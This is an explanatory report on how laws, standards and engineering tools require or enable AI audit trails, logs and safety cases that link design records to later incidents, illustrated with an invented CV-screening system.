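South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, including systems that evaluate people for jobs or loans. Operators must have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results as far as is technically feasible, measures to protect users, and human supervision. They must also keep documents showing what they did to make the system safe and reliable. The Act itself sets no retention period and does not require operators to tie those documents to particular versions,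 outputs or incidents, so an operator could satisfy the record-keeping duty with a well-organised compliance file.

The US and Canadian governments have written rules for their own agencies. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 and gave federal agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. An agency must test the system before use, write an impact assessment, and monitor the system afterwards for poor performance and harm. It must update the assessment periodically, and an official must accept the remaining risk. Monitoring should inform the next assessment, but each agency decides how a particular finding gets into it, and the memorandum sets no retention period specific to AI. New York City's hiring-audit law requires a yearly bias audit but does not require monitoring that feeds into the next one.

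Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. They must publish the result and revise it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. The assessment is a questionnaire in which departments report whether the system keeps an audit trail of its decisions, whether that trail identifies the exact version used for each one, and whether the department keeps a log of all changes to the model.

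Those questions describe much of a maintained audit trail, but a department may answer no. Each yes earns mitigation points, and earning at least 80 per cent of the available points cuts the department's raw impact score by 15 per cent, which can lighten its duties. Canada thus treats a version-linked trail as good practice that earns credit, so an investigator can use one only where the department chose to build it.

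### Medical devices: reports that must change the file

EU medical-device law has the clearest requirement to update design records with evidence from a product's use. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer collects data on its device after release and must use them to update its assessment of benefits and risks, its design information and its instructions. It must also update the technical documentation to reflect these changes.

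A medical device's periodic safety update report covers the conclusions from the monitoring data, any corrective action and the reasons for it, sales volume, and an estimate of how many people use the device. Manufacturers must update the report at least once a year for higher-risk devices (classes IIb and III) and at least every two years for class IIa devices. The European Commission proposed longer intervals in December 2025. The report is part of the technical documentation, which the manufacturer keeps for ten years after the last device goes on the market, or 15 years for implants.

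If CV-screening software were a class IIa device, its provider would have to report at least every two years on what monitoring under its plan had shown and what the provider had changed as a result. This safety report would summarize totals, so it could show that outcomes worsened after month 9, but it would not help anyone reconstruct an individual applicant's ranking.

US law also lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer normally needs fresh clearance for each significant change, which is impractical for software that is retrained often. In December 2022 Congress gave legal force to the *predetermined change control plan*, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. For software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the process would run as follows:

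1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, for example retraining the model on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for those changes. The protocol states which data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and at what thresholds, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests control the risks. The FDA also recommends a table that matches each change to its part of the protocol.
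4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. After release, the manufacturer retrains the model and runs the promised tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer documents the results in its quality system and releases the update without a new application.
6. If the version fails, or the change goes beyond the plan, the manufacturer can't rely on the authorisation. It has to fix the problem or assess whether the change needs a new application.

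An investigator can check each update against the fixed plan. The update should correspond to a change the FDA authorised, a test the manufacturer specified beforehand and a dated result. In the CV case, such a plan would help settle whether the month-9 update was a substantial modification. The manufacturer would also find it hard to lower a threshold quietly after a disappointing test, because the regulator already holds the original plan.

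The plan links a device's design to later changes more firmly than it links reports of harm to the design. Congress allowed the FDA to require a notification if a device does not function as intended under its plan, and the guidance recommends monitoring in real use. Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions follow older rules that apply to all devices, generally with a 30-day deadline. Matching such a report to a particular retrained version depends on the manufacturer's own version records. The FDA's quality rules partly address this gap. Since February 2026 they have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to use feedback from devices in use as a potential input to risk management. Change control plans are also optional, and a manufacturer that never retrains its model does not need one.

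### Broker-dealers: every earlier version must be recoverable

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which covers the records of firms that trade securities, defines an audit trail in unusually exact terms. It has no provisions specific to AI.

SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a brokerage firm must create, such as a ticket for each customer order. Rule 17a-4 sets how long the firm must keep them: six years for ledgers and similar books, and three for most order tickets and business communications. From 1997, a firm that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Firms complained that this often meant running a separate archive only for regulators. In October 2022, the SEC added an alternative that lets a firm keep records in an ordinary, editable system if that system maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail.

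If an employee enters an order ticket for 1,000 shares at 14:02 and changes it to 100 at 14:05, the system must keep the modification, the time of both actions and, where applicable, the identity of the person who made them. It must also keep enough information to re-create the original ticket. The same applies if the employee deletes the ticket. The system must automatically verify that its storage processes are complete and accurate, and the firm must have a backup or equivalent redundancy. If a regulator asks for the ticket, the firm must be able to produce it and its audit trail in both human-readable form and a usable electronic format. A senior officer or an outside party must also commit in writing to give regulators access if the firm does not.

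If this rule applied to the AI Act's technical file, the CV provider could edit the file in month 9 but would have to keep the month-0 text, the time of the edit and the editor's name. An investigator could see at once whether the provider had lowered its stated accuracy when it released the update.

Rule 17a-4, though, requires firms to track changes to each record, but not to link one record to another. A firm can have a complete history of an order ticket that doesn't identify which version of the trading algorithm produced the order. Rule 17a-3 requires firms to record written customer complaints about their staff and how they resolved them, but not to trace a complaint to a software change. The audit trail under Rule 17a-4 also doesn't have to include the reason for an edit. The change control plan, by contrast, requires a purpose and a test for each change but specifies little about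 how to store the evidence. A regime that combined Rule 17a-4 with the change control plan would come close to a maintained audit trail for design, but would still need something like the EU's safety report to link outcomes back to it.

| Regime | Who keeps what | Minimum period | Must outcomes feed back into design records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Developer: versions, changelogs, update notices. Deployer: records showing compliance | Three years from the record (developer) or decision (deployer) | No |
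| California employment rules | Employer: applications, selection criteria, system data | Four years | No, but the response to bias tests counts as evidence |
| California privacy rules | Larger business: every version of its risk assessment | Five years, or as long as processing continues if longer | Only through reviews and updates after harmful changes |
| South Korea | Operator: documents on safety measures | None in the Act itself | Not expressly |
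| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency: tests, impact assessment, monitoring | None specific to AI | Partly, through periodic updates |
| Canada's directive | Federal department: impact assessment; version-linked trail earns credit | None specific to AI | Partly, through scheduled revisions |
| EU medical devices | Manufacturer: technical documentation, including safety reports | Ten years after the last device is sold; 15 for implants | Yes |
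| US medical devices with a change control plan | Manufacturer: plan, test results, quality records | Device's lifetime, and at least two years from release | Partly, through the quality system |
| US broker-dealers, rule 17a-4 | Firm: trading and business records, with all edits if it uses the audit-trail option | Three or six years for most records | No |

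## What do the logging standards tell engineers to record?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to cover events relevant to risk, monitoring and oversight, but leaves most of their contents to the provider. These categories are too broad for an engineer to program from, so someone first has to decide whether the CV-screening system writes an entry each time it scores a CV, whether the entry contains the CV or only a reference number, and how it identifies the software version. These decisions also determine what investigators can examine later, because they may be unable to recover an unrecorded score once the software has changed.

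In EU product law, harmonised standards turn such general duties into engineering requirements. The law sets essential requirements. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) defines these as the results to achieve or the hazards to deal with, without any technical solution. The European standards bodies then write a solution at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies Article 12.

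Under the compliance checklist by Punzi and colleagues, a provider has to choose between logging only metadata, such as times and version numbers, and logging the full content the system processed. It also has to check that the metadata are enough to reconstruct a chain of events. If the system calls an outside AI model, the log should identify that model and record what it returned. In the CV case, metadata alone might show that version 2 scored a certain CV at 10:04, while the full content might show that the system had read two years of parental leave as unemployment. Without a record of the outside call, the provider might be unable to tell whether the error came from its own month-9 update or from a change by the language model's developer.

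### An international standard and a European one

Most of the guidance on what to record will come from two documents. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 sets out general capabilities and requirements for logging in AI systems anywhere, while the European draft prEN 18229-1 ties logging to the purposes in Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) attributes this division to the Vienna Agreement, under which ISO and CEN have avoided duplicating each other's work since 1991. The European draft lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of its content becomes part of the European requirements.

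Neither document is final. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, but ISO and IEC appear not to have published it by early December. DIN, the German standards institute, still lists it as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. CEN sent prEN 18229-1 out for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it on 30 May 2027. That would leave providers of CV-screening systems about six months before the logging duty applies to them, and the presumption of compliance won't apply until the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

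Both texts are behind a paywall. The free sample of the European draft stops in clause 5.2, so its detailed rules on which events to log appear only as titles in the contents list. The free sample of the November 2025 version of the international draft stops in clause 6.2, but the German technology association VDE provides a short summary of the later clauses.

### ISO/IEC 24970: risk decides what to log

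ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (November 2025 draft) makes risk the main basis for choosing events. The organisation must consider risk when it decides which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. For example, a CV-screening system might detect gaps in employment. The provider would treat a gap as relevant if its risk analysis suggested that gaps distort scores, and would log it if the entry helped to manage that risk.

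The draft also requires the technical documentation to explain and justify, where applicable, the criteria for choosing events. The documentation must cover limits on storage and privacy, how long to keep the data, and what the system does if the log's memory is full. These explanations help an investigator who finds nothing in the log. If the CV system recorded no employment gaps, the documentation should show whether the provider considered recording them and why it decided not to.

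The requirement to link entries is weaker. The system must make connections between events traceable if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider could dispute any of these three conditions. The draft only recommends timestamps, but any that are used must be accurate enough for the type of event. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the design clause more ambitiously, as advice to connect each entry with the design choices, data flows and controls behind it. VDE uses "should", which marks a recommendation in a standard, so a provider might comply without building that link.

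Three kinds of event trigger a log entry. The first comes from ordinary operation, such as a software error, an unusual input, or a user's request and its outcome. The second comes from automated monitoring, such as when a tool detects unwanted bias or a drift in the model's behaviour. The third comes from human oversight. According to VDE's summary, the log must then contain mostly information about errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery. These details describe a crash better than a discriminatory ranking, which produces no error code because the software ran normally. Logging the request's outcome could still capture the applicant's rank of 212th, but bias triggers an entry only if somebody has installed a tool to detect it.

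The draft includes an information model, which is an example of how to structure log data, but according to VDE, the standard does not require a fixed format. The employer, the provider and the language model's developer could therefore all follow ISO/IEC 24970 and still keep logs that a reviewer has to match by hand.

### prEN 18229-1: events for the Act's purposes

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the European draft, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. An engineer could therefore log that a monthly bias check failed to run, or that nobody opened a CV before the employer rejected it. Without such entries, someone reading the log could not tell whether a check was missed or was done but not recorded.

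The draft's table of contents groups events by purpose. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of what each group might include in the CV case.

| Purpose of the events | Possible log entry |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations in which the system may present a risk | Average scores for applicants with career breaks fall sharply within a week |
| Analysing other situations that can endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The system cannot read the dates on a CV and scores it anyway |
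| Indicating a potential substantial modification | Version 2 replaces version 1 and gives more weight to unbroken employment |
| Post-market monitoring | Weekly shortlisting totals, by software version |
| Helping the deployer to monitor the system | The employer cuts the shortlist from 50 names to 30 |

The group on substantial modifications matters most for traceability because it could put the month-9 update in the same log as the rankings. An investigator could then see which applicants the system scored before the update and which it scored after.

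A separate clause covers remote biometric identification, and its headings follow the minimum log contents that the Act already prescribes for those systems. The provider of a CV-screening system still has to decide for itself what to log.

The draft also defines traceability, a word the Act uses in Article 12 without defining. The general definition, taken from the quality management standard, covers how people specified, developed, tested, operated and retired a system. A note narrows this for Article 12, where the logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and operated within its intended purpose. This tests the product, so an authority could establish that the CV system ran as released without learning why one applicant ranked 212th. If the released version itself marked down career breaks, the system would still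 pass.

The draft could shrink the retention gap for irreversible harms. The provider must check the hazardous situations it has identified against a table, which sets extra requirements for situations with certain characteristics. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. It is debatable whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible, since the employer has filled the post but a court can still award compensation. If the provider accepts that it is, deleting the applicant's log in month 15 would be hard to justify under the standard, even though the Act's six-month minimum had passed.

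The contents list also includes a clause on "continual reassessment of events to log". The international draft explains that this is needed because developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and what is relevant changes over time. Reassessment doesn't recover events that were never logged. If the provider starts to log employment gaps in month 15, after the complaint, it still has no record of them for month 9. The provider should also keep dated copies of its logging settings. Otherwise, an investigator who finds no entry cannot tell whether the event never happened or the system was not yet recording it.

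### Which standards link logs to design risks?

The logging drafts depend on a risk analysis governed by a third draft, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228). It sets out how a provider identifies hazards, estimates and controls risks, maintains a risk management file, and collects, reviews and acts on information after release. prEN 18228 and prEN 18229-1 each list the other as a normative reference. If both drafts are adopted in this form, European law would tie the choice of log events to the provider's list of hazards. The text of prEN 18228 may still change, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November 2026 as the German deadline for comments.

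The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that it was the first published standard in support of the Act. (The October date in the European Parliament's briefing may refer to a later step, such as citation in the Official Journal.) The October 2025 draft of the standard has clauses on changes to AI systems, post-market monitoring, serious incidents and failures to meet requirements. It defines a complaint as a statement that a system breaks the rules or has caused or is causing harm, so the rejected applicant's letter would count even before anyone had proved it right.

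ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system of any organisation that develops or uses AI. It became a European standard in March 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2026). A company could manage its AI work well under the standard and still leave employment gaps out of one product's log.

| Standard | Status in early December 2026 | Does it link logs to design risks? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Yes. Risk determines which events to log, and the documentation must justify the choice |
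| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, publication planned for May 2027 | Yes. Identified hazardous situations affect how traceable the system must be |
| prEN 18228 | Draft, publication planned for March 2027 | Indirectly, through its reference to prEN 18229-1 and its clauses on information after release |
| EN 18286 | Published | Indirectly, through procedures for changes, monitoring and incidents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published | Not for a particular system; it covers the organisation |

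Choosing events by risk keeps logs small and gives each entry a purpose, but it leaves out events linked to risks that the analysis missed. A provider that never thought of career breaks as a hazard has no risk-based reason to log them, yet that is when an investigator most needs the log. The European draft partly allows for this, as it states that a provider may not have identified a risk before release and provides for reassessment. For CV screening, a better safeguard would be to log the version, input, score and rank for every applicant, whether or not anyone had foreseen a problem.

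### Do system logs miss the people?

Even that basic entry would not explain what the recruiter did with the ranking. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are "conformance-insufficient" where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. Many serious failures, it argues, come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that exists only on paper. The paper proposes a minimum trace with six elements. In the CV case they might work like this:

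- **Authority transitions:** the moment when the decision passes from the software to the recruiter, or back.
- **Declared and observed role:** the employer describes the ranking as advice, but recruiters reject everyone below 50th place.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** whether the recruiter opened the CV before rejecting the applicant.
- **Repair episodes:** a recruiter notices that the system misread a date and corrects it.
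- **Grounding signals:** roughly, signs of whether the recruiter and the system were working from the same understanding of the task.
- **Final decision ownership:** the name of the person who made the rejection final.

The paper tests the idea on an invented hiring workflow and on *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about a chatbot that misinformed a customer. These examples illustrate what the trace would contain but cannot show how often it would change the result of an investigation.

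The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 includes triggers for human oversight, gives a user's override as an example of an event, and defines the transfer of control from one controller to another. A log would probably record a recruiter moving an applicant up the list, but it may contain no trace of a recruiter who accepts every ranking unread, because that recruiter overrides nothing. The European definition of an event would permit an entry for the missing review but does not require one.

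*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) makes a weaker legal case for richer records than practical one. It accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12, and finds a stronger basis for richer records in Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. On that view, the provider could comply with the letter of the logging rules and still lack evidence that meaningful oversight was possible. This seems the better reading, because the three purposes in Article 12 concern the system's risks and operation and do not clearly cover a recruiter's conduct. Richer records are still needed in practice because, under California's privacy rules, for instance, whether the duties apply at all can depend on how the recruiter used the ranking.

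Logs of human behaviour are also easy to misread. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes logging how responsibility for a task moves between a person and an AI system, including when the person inspects the output. It warns that someone who delegates a lot but steps in promptly may oversee the system better than someone who delegates little and inspects nothing. The number of overrides would therefore be a poor measure of how careful the recruiter is.

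Logging can also affect the recruiter's own privacy. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports that a firm installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing what language-model applications do. The team could then inspect model calls and diagnose errors, but the logs identified only the client organisation, not the individual who oversaw the result. Identifying that person would mean changing how users log in and how the system records them, and could conflict with data privacy. The Act requires names only for remote biometric identification, so a CV-screening provider could also lawfully log only the client organisation. The employer would then need its own record of which recruiter acted.

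### Agents that take many steps

AI agents make the problem harder because they pursue a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, often with tools such as search engines, databases and email. Suppose the provider turns its CV screener into an agent that reads the CV, asks another company's agent to check the applicant's employment history, adjusts the score and emails a rejection. A log of only the original CV and the final score would omit the step at which the career break lowered the score.

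*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) found no mention of agents, orchestration or reasoning in the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk documentation and record-keeping. The paper notes that the Act treats a pipeline of several services and a model as one AI system with one provider and one deployer. An authority can find that the system failed a set of requirements, but the Act doesn't give it a smaller unit, such as a step, to attribute the failure to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that high-risk agents create a legal obligation to reconstruct the chain of authorisation. Article 12 is too general to establish this clearly, and the paper acknowledges that no regulation mandates the specific technical requirements it develops.

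More detailed logs help only if they record the right information. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found that many agent traces help developers reproduce a failure but lack what an affected person would need in a dispute. A tool history may show that the agent sent a message, but not whose request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it or who can retract it. Keeping everything would not solve this, because the logs would fill up with workers' actions, passwords and private records. The paper recommends limits on what the logs are used for, who can access them and how long they are kept, along with a way to extract the minimum evidence for a dispute.

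Engineers already have a usable specification for logging approvals. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that the verification standard of OWASP, a software-security organisation, requires audit logs to record who approved each security-critical action initiated by an AI system, along with the time, the details of the action and the outcome. In the CV case, the log would name whoever approved the rejection email. However, a provider might not apply the requirement to an ordinary rejection, because it covers only security-critical actions.

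A fuller record of an agent would include its inputs, each tool call with its parameters and results, the plans it rejected and the retrieved information that influenced its choice. Google's approach to securing agents includes much of this, with intermediate reasoning where feasible, and treats the logs as a target for attackers. The logged reasoning should be used cautiously as evidence, because a model's written explanation may differ from what determined its output. OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of the agent's actions so they can check its work without approving every step. Neither the operator's log nor the user's ledger would automatically reach the rejected applicant, who is not a user of the system.

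Only the agent's developer can build most of these records into the software. The deployer has to adapt them to its own use, protect them and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, software called the orchestration layer assigns their tasks and passes their results along, so whoever runs it is the natural party to keep the trail coherent. This works inside one company, but in the CV example the employment checker belongs to another. The provider can record its question to the checker and the answer, but it cannot see how the checker arrived at it.

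*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes a schema with a field for information that separate logs lose: which systems contributed to a decision, how the process combined their outputs, and what the agreement between the systems specified. The paper found no earlier source that treated this information as a distinct requirement. A common format would also help. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft from the body that develops many internet standards, specifies verifiable records of agents' conversations, so that an operator can compare what an agent did with what it was supposed to do. Even with a shared format, an investigator could put the provider's and the employment checker's logs together only if both had agreed to record the same case number.

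## How can design records, logs and incidents be joined?

An investigator can join two records if both contain the same identifier for the same thing. If the CV provider's test report, its release approval and the ranking log all contain the label "version 2", one search finds all three. If the test report has only a build date, the approval has a project nickname and the log has a serial number, somebody has to match them by hand, usually from memory and old emails.

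Engineers have built most of the parts for a joined record but have rarely combined them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools that put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in working AI systems. Many of the tools monitor live behaviour, trace data or check compliance, but few connect live signals, model history, human responsibility and compliance evidence. Few of the studies followed a tool through long use in production.

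### What must the records share?

An identifier is useful only if it always refers to the same thing. The label "current model" fails in the CV case because it means version 1 in month 8 and version 2 in month 10. Everything that can change a ranking therefore needs its own version number: the scoring code, the language model, the instructions the code sends to that model, and the employer's settings. Test data need one too. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12 of the EU AI Act, recommends a unique identifier for each dataset and for each run of the process that generates a model. A developer can then trace a bad output in the log back to the run that produced the model and the data used in that run.

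People can still attach the wrong label to a file. One safeguard is to compute the identifier from the file itself. The result, called a *hash*, is a short string that changes if anyone alters the content. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that identify datasets, scripts, settings and trained models by their hashes. If the hash of the model running at the employer differs from the hash in the approval, somebody released a different model from the one the manager approved.

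A shared identifier shows that two records concern the same thing, but not how they relate. A test report and a release may both refer to version 2 even though the test was run a week after the release. Some projects therefore store the relationships in a graph that connects each dataset to the training run that used it, each run to the model it produced, and each model to the person who approved it. Nirujan and colleagues describe two such projects. Both use a standard web vocabulary for provenance, so a reviewer can search the graph for the origin of some data or for a missing approval. A graph takes effort to maintain, and for the CV case, a plain "refers to" field in each entry would provide most of the benefit.

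When people write documentation by hand after development, it soon goes out of date, a problem that Nirujan and colleagues call code–document drift. DocML, a tool in their review, works inside the notebook software many data scientists use. It links documentation to code and prompts developers to fill in information as they work. If the CV provider had linked its paragraph on employment gaps to the scoring code, the month-9 change to that code could have prompted someone to reread the paragraph.

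### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues set out a full design for a joined record, in three layers called capture, store and use.

In the capture layer, small pieces of software called *emitters* sit inside the tools engineers already use and write a structured event whenever something relevant happens. A training tool emits an event when a run starts or an evaluation ends. A release tool emits one when a version goes live or a setting changes. The live service emits events for requests, responses, signs of drift and incidents.

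People record their decisions on a short form. An *approval* permits someone to use a dataset, release a version or extend it to more users. A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a normal control, limited in time or scope. An *attestation* is a statement that, for example, an evaluation is complete or a licence covers the data. Each decision event lists the decision's owner, the reason, the versions it covers, any conditions, and references to supporting documents such as a test report. The same chronological record includes decisions and technical events, so a reviewer can see whether the approval came before or after the release.

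The store layer appends new entries and never edits old ones. Each entry contains a hash of the one before it, which makes tampering detectable. This layer also lets companies join their records without sharing everything in them. The developer of the language model could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own record, with a version number and a hash, while keeping its training data private. The CV provider could then cite that reference when it logs a call to the model.

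The use layer consists of tools for reviewers. They can verify the record, filter it by identifier to build a timeline, compare two releases, and export the entries that bear on one investigation. This works because every event has the same core fields:

| Core field | Content |
|---|---|
| event_id, timestamp | A unique number for the event, and when it happened |
| system, actor | The system concerned, and the person or program that acted |
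| event_type | For example, evaluation, approval, deployment or incident |
| model_id, dataset_id, deployment_id | The identifiers that join one event to another |
| details | Anything else, in free form |
| prev_hash, curr_hash, optional signature | Evidence of whether anyone has altered the record |

None of the core fields identifies a hazard, a design requirement or an incident. An organisation could put these in "details", but free text is hard to search, because one engineer will write "REQ-12" and another "the fairness requirement". Ojewale and colleagues allow for sector-specific extensions, called profiles, that add compulsory fields and rules. One of their examples is a rule that no deployment may finish without a prior approval. A profile for high-risk systems should also make the hazard, requirement and incident numbers compulsory. Otherwise the trail will link versions to approvals,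 but linking either to a harm will still depend on how someone reads the free text.

A small open-source Python library implements part of the architecture as a proof of concept. It can record training runs, live requests and human decisions, and check whether anyone has altered the chain of entries. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate it with two invented scenarios. One is the bank chatbot, and in the other, a hospital using an assistant that drafts clinical notes finds that patients' follow-up care came late. The library is good evidence that developers can add this kind of logging with few changes to their code. The paper does not show whether it helps investigators find answers faster, because no investigator has used it there on a real case.

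Ojewale and colleagues discuss other limits besides the volume of entries. Real products combine several components, whose records will match only if their makers coordinate the formats. Detailed logs could also be used to watch workers and users. They call for studies of how auditors and regulators use audit trails, and for field experiments on whether having one changes anyone's behaviour.

*Traccia* (2026) describes a similar platform built on OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting data from running software. Its example, also illustrative, is a loan-approval assistant whose live records lead to human review and then to compliance evidence. The stated aim is to produce that evidence as a side effect of running the application, which is realistic for recording versions and times but less so for recording reasons.

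### Turning a design assumption into an alarm

Joined records help most when the design file contains claims that can be tested against later data. Suppose the CV provider assumed that unbroken employment predicts good job performance, and that rewarding it would not unfairly exclude people with career breaks. If the file recorded these assumptions only as prose, they could become false and nobody might notice for ten years.

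In their compliance checklist, Punzi and colleagues ask providers to state which features of a candidate they assume predict job performance. One form of evidence they suggest is an *ablation test*, in which the developer removes one attribute from a CV and observes how the score changes. This covers the period before release. After release, the provider needs a measurement, which Denney and Pai (2024) call an *indicator* in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*. It consists of a metric, a threshold that the metric should or should not reach, and an exposure, meaning the amount of operation over which to measure it. The provider needs the exposure to decide whether a single afternoon of bad results counts as a breach.

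In the CV case, the chain from assumption to revision might look like this:

| Link | Invented content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system unfairly screens out applicants with career breaks |
| Requirement | Their selection rate must be at least 0.80 of the rate for other applicants |
| Metric | The selection rate with a career break divided by the rate without one |
| Threshold and exposure | 0.80, over each batch of 2,000 applicants |
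| Monitored event | The ratio for a batch falls below 0.80 and the software raises an alarm |
| Incident | A rejected applicant complains about the treatment of a career break |
| Revised requirement | The provider must repeat the ratio test before every release |

Each link has its own number and refers to the one before it. The provider also has to make sure the log contains the data needed to calculate the metric. For each risk, *Record-Keeping* advises the compliance team to ask developers whether existing logs can track the events that lead to it, and to define new log events if the logs cannot. Here the log has to record whether each CV contains a career break, which a general-purpose log probably would not do.

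The provider can calculate this metric straight away, whereas accuracy is much harder to monitor because nobody learns how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. A ratio below 0.80 is a reason to investigate, but the ratio cannot prove either discrimination or fair treatment, because the two groups may differ in other relevant ways.

Denney and Pai stress that the definition of the metric has to stay fixed when the system changes. Suppose the provider counted any gap of six months or more as a career break in month 0, then raised the threshold to twelve months in month 9. The ratio might recover even though applicants with eight-month gaps fared as badly as before.

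The same chain can be used to block a release as well as to explain one. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that link each legal obligation to a control, an automatic check and the resulting evidence, and that block a release if the evidence is missing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) maps the Act's duties to such checks and distinguishes controls, which concern an organisation's processes, from tests of how the system behaves. The distinction matters because a provider could pass a control by having a procedure for ratio tests but still release version 2 without running one.

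### Safety cases with live measurements

A design file can be organised as a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Evidence can support or undermine each claim in the argument. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers are supposed to develop them from the start of a system's design until its retirement. In the CV example, the top claim might be that the system does not unfairly exclude applicants with career breaks. Narrower claims, such as the ratio requirement, would sit below it, and the test results would sit below those.

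Safety cases can also become documents kept only for compliance. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), the engineer Ewen Denney acknowledges the perception that "you get it approved and then forget about it", and argues that people should keep updating a safety case as they learn more about the hazards.

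*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed a way to join design records, logs and incidents, using an example from aviation. Denney and Pai later described it as the first suggestion to connect safety monitoring to actions that modify the safety argument. If live data contradict a claim in that argument, someone has to fix the system or revise the claim.

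Denney and Pai then quantified the links. In their illustrative example, an aircraft taxis itself using a neural network to follow the centre line of the runway. One safeguard, which switches the network off when it goes wrong, worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, a success rate of 0.75. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, to clear the runway sooner. Judged by its original definition, the safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 operations. Adding these results to the tests gives 30 successes in 42, or 0.71. After a further update for how often the runway markings are obscured, the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway is about 1.5 times the approved level, although it stays within the same broad risk category. When the operator loosens another safeguard, the chance rises to about 15 times the approved level.

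Denney and Pai use the term *practical drift* for small compromises that look harmless but use up the safety margin. The loss is hard to notice while nothing goes wrong, and the margin can be gone before any aircraft has run off the runway. A provider that ships minor updates every month faces the same risk, and a file that describes only the latest version cannot show it.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, apply the idea to a machine-learning system that detects traffic cones. Each claim has three numbers that add up to 1: belief that it is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, they are:

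- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then raise the uncertainty because the test data may be flawed. During operation, a monitor examines ten video frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Frames without violations raise belief slowly, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. The method deliberately departs from ordinary statistical updating, in which a few failures would barely change the estimate after thousands of successes.

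The demonstration took place in a simulator, where the monitor has the exact position of every cone. A real vehicle lacks this information, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate data and well-chosen thresholds. But the method does address a common weakness. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint, with no measure of confidence. In the CV case, a ratio of 0.70 would trigger the same alarm for 40 applicants as for 2,000, even though the result from 40 would prove very little.

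Updates can also weaken a claim before any new data arrive. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies which parts of a safety case an update or persistent alarm affects, so engineers know which evidence to renew. Applied to the month-9 update, it should have marked the old ratio test as out of date.

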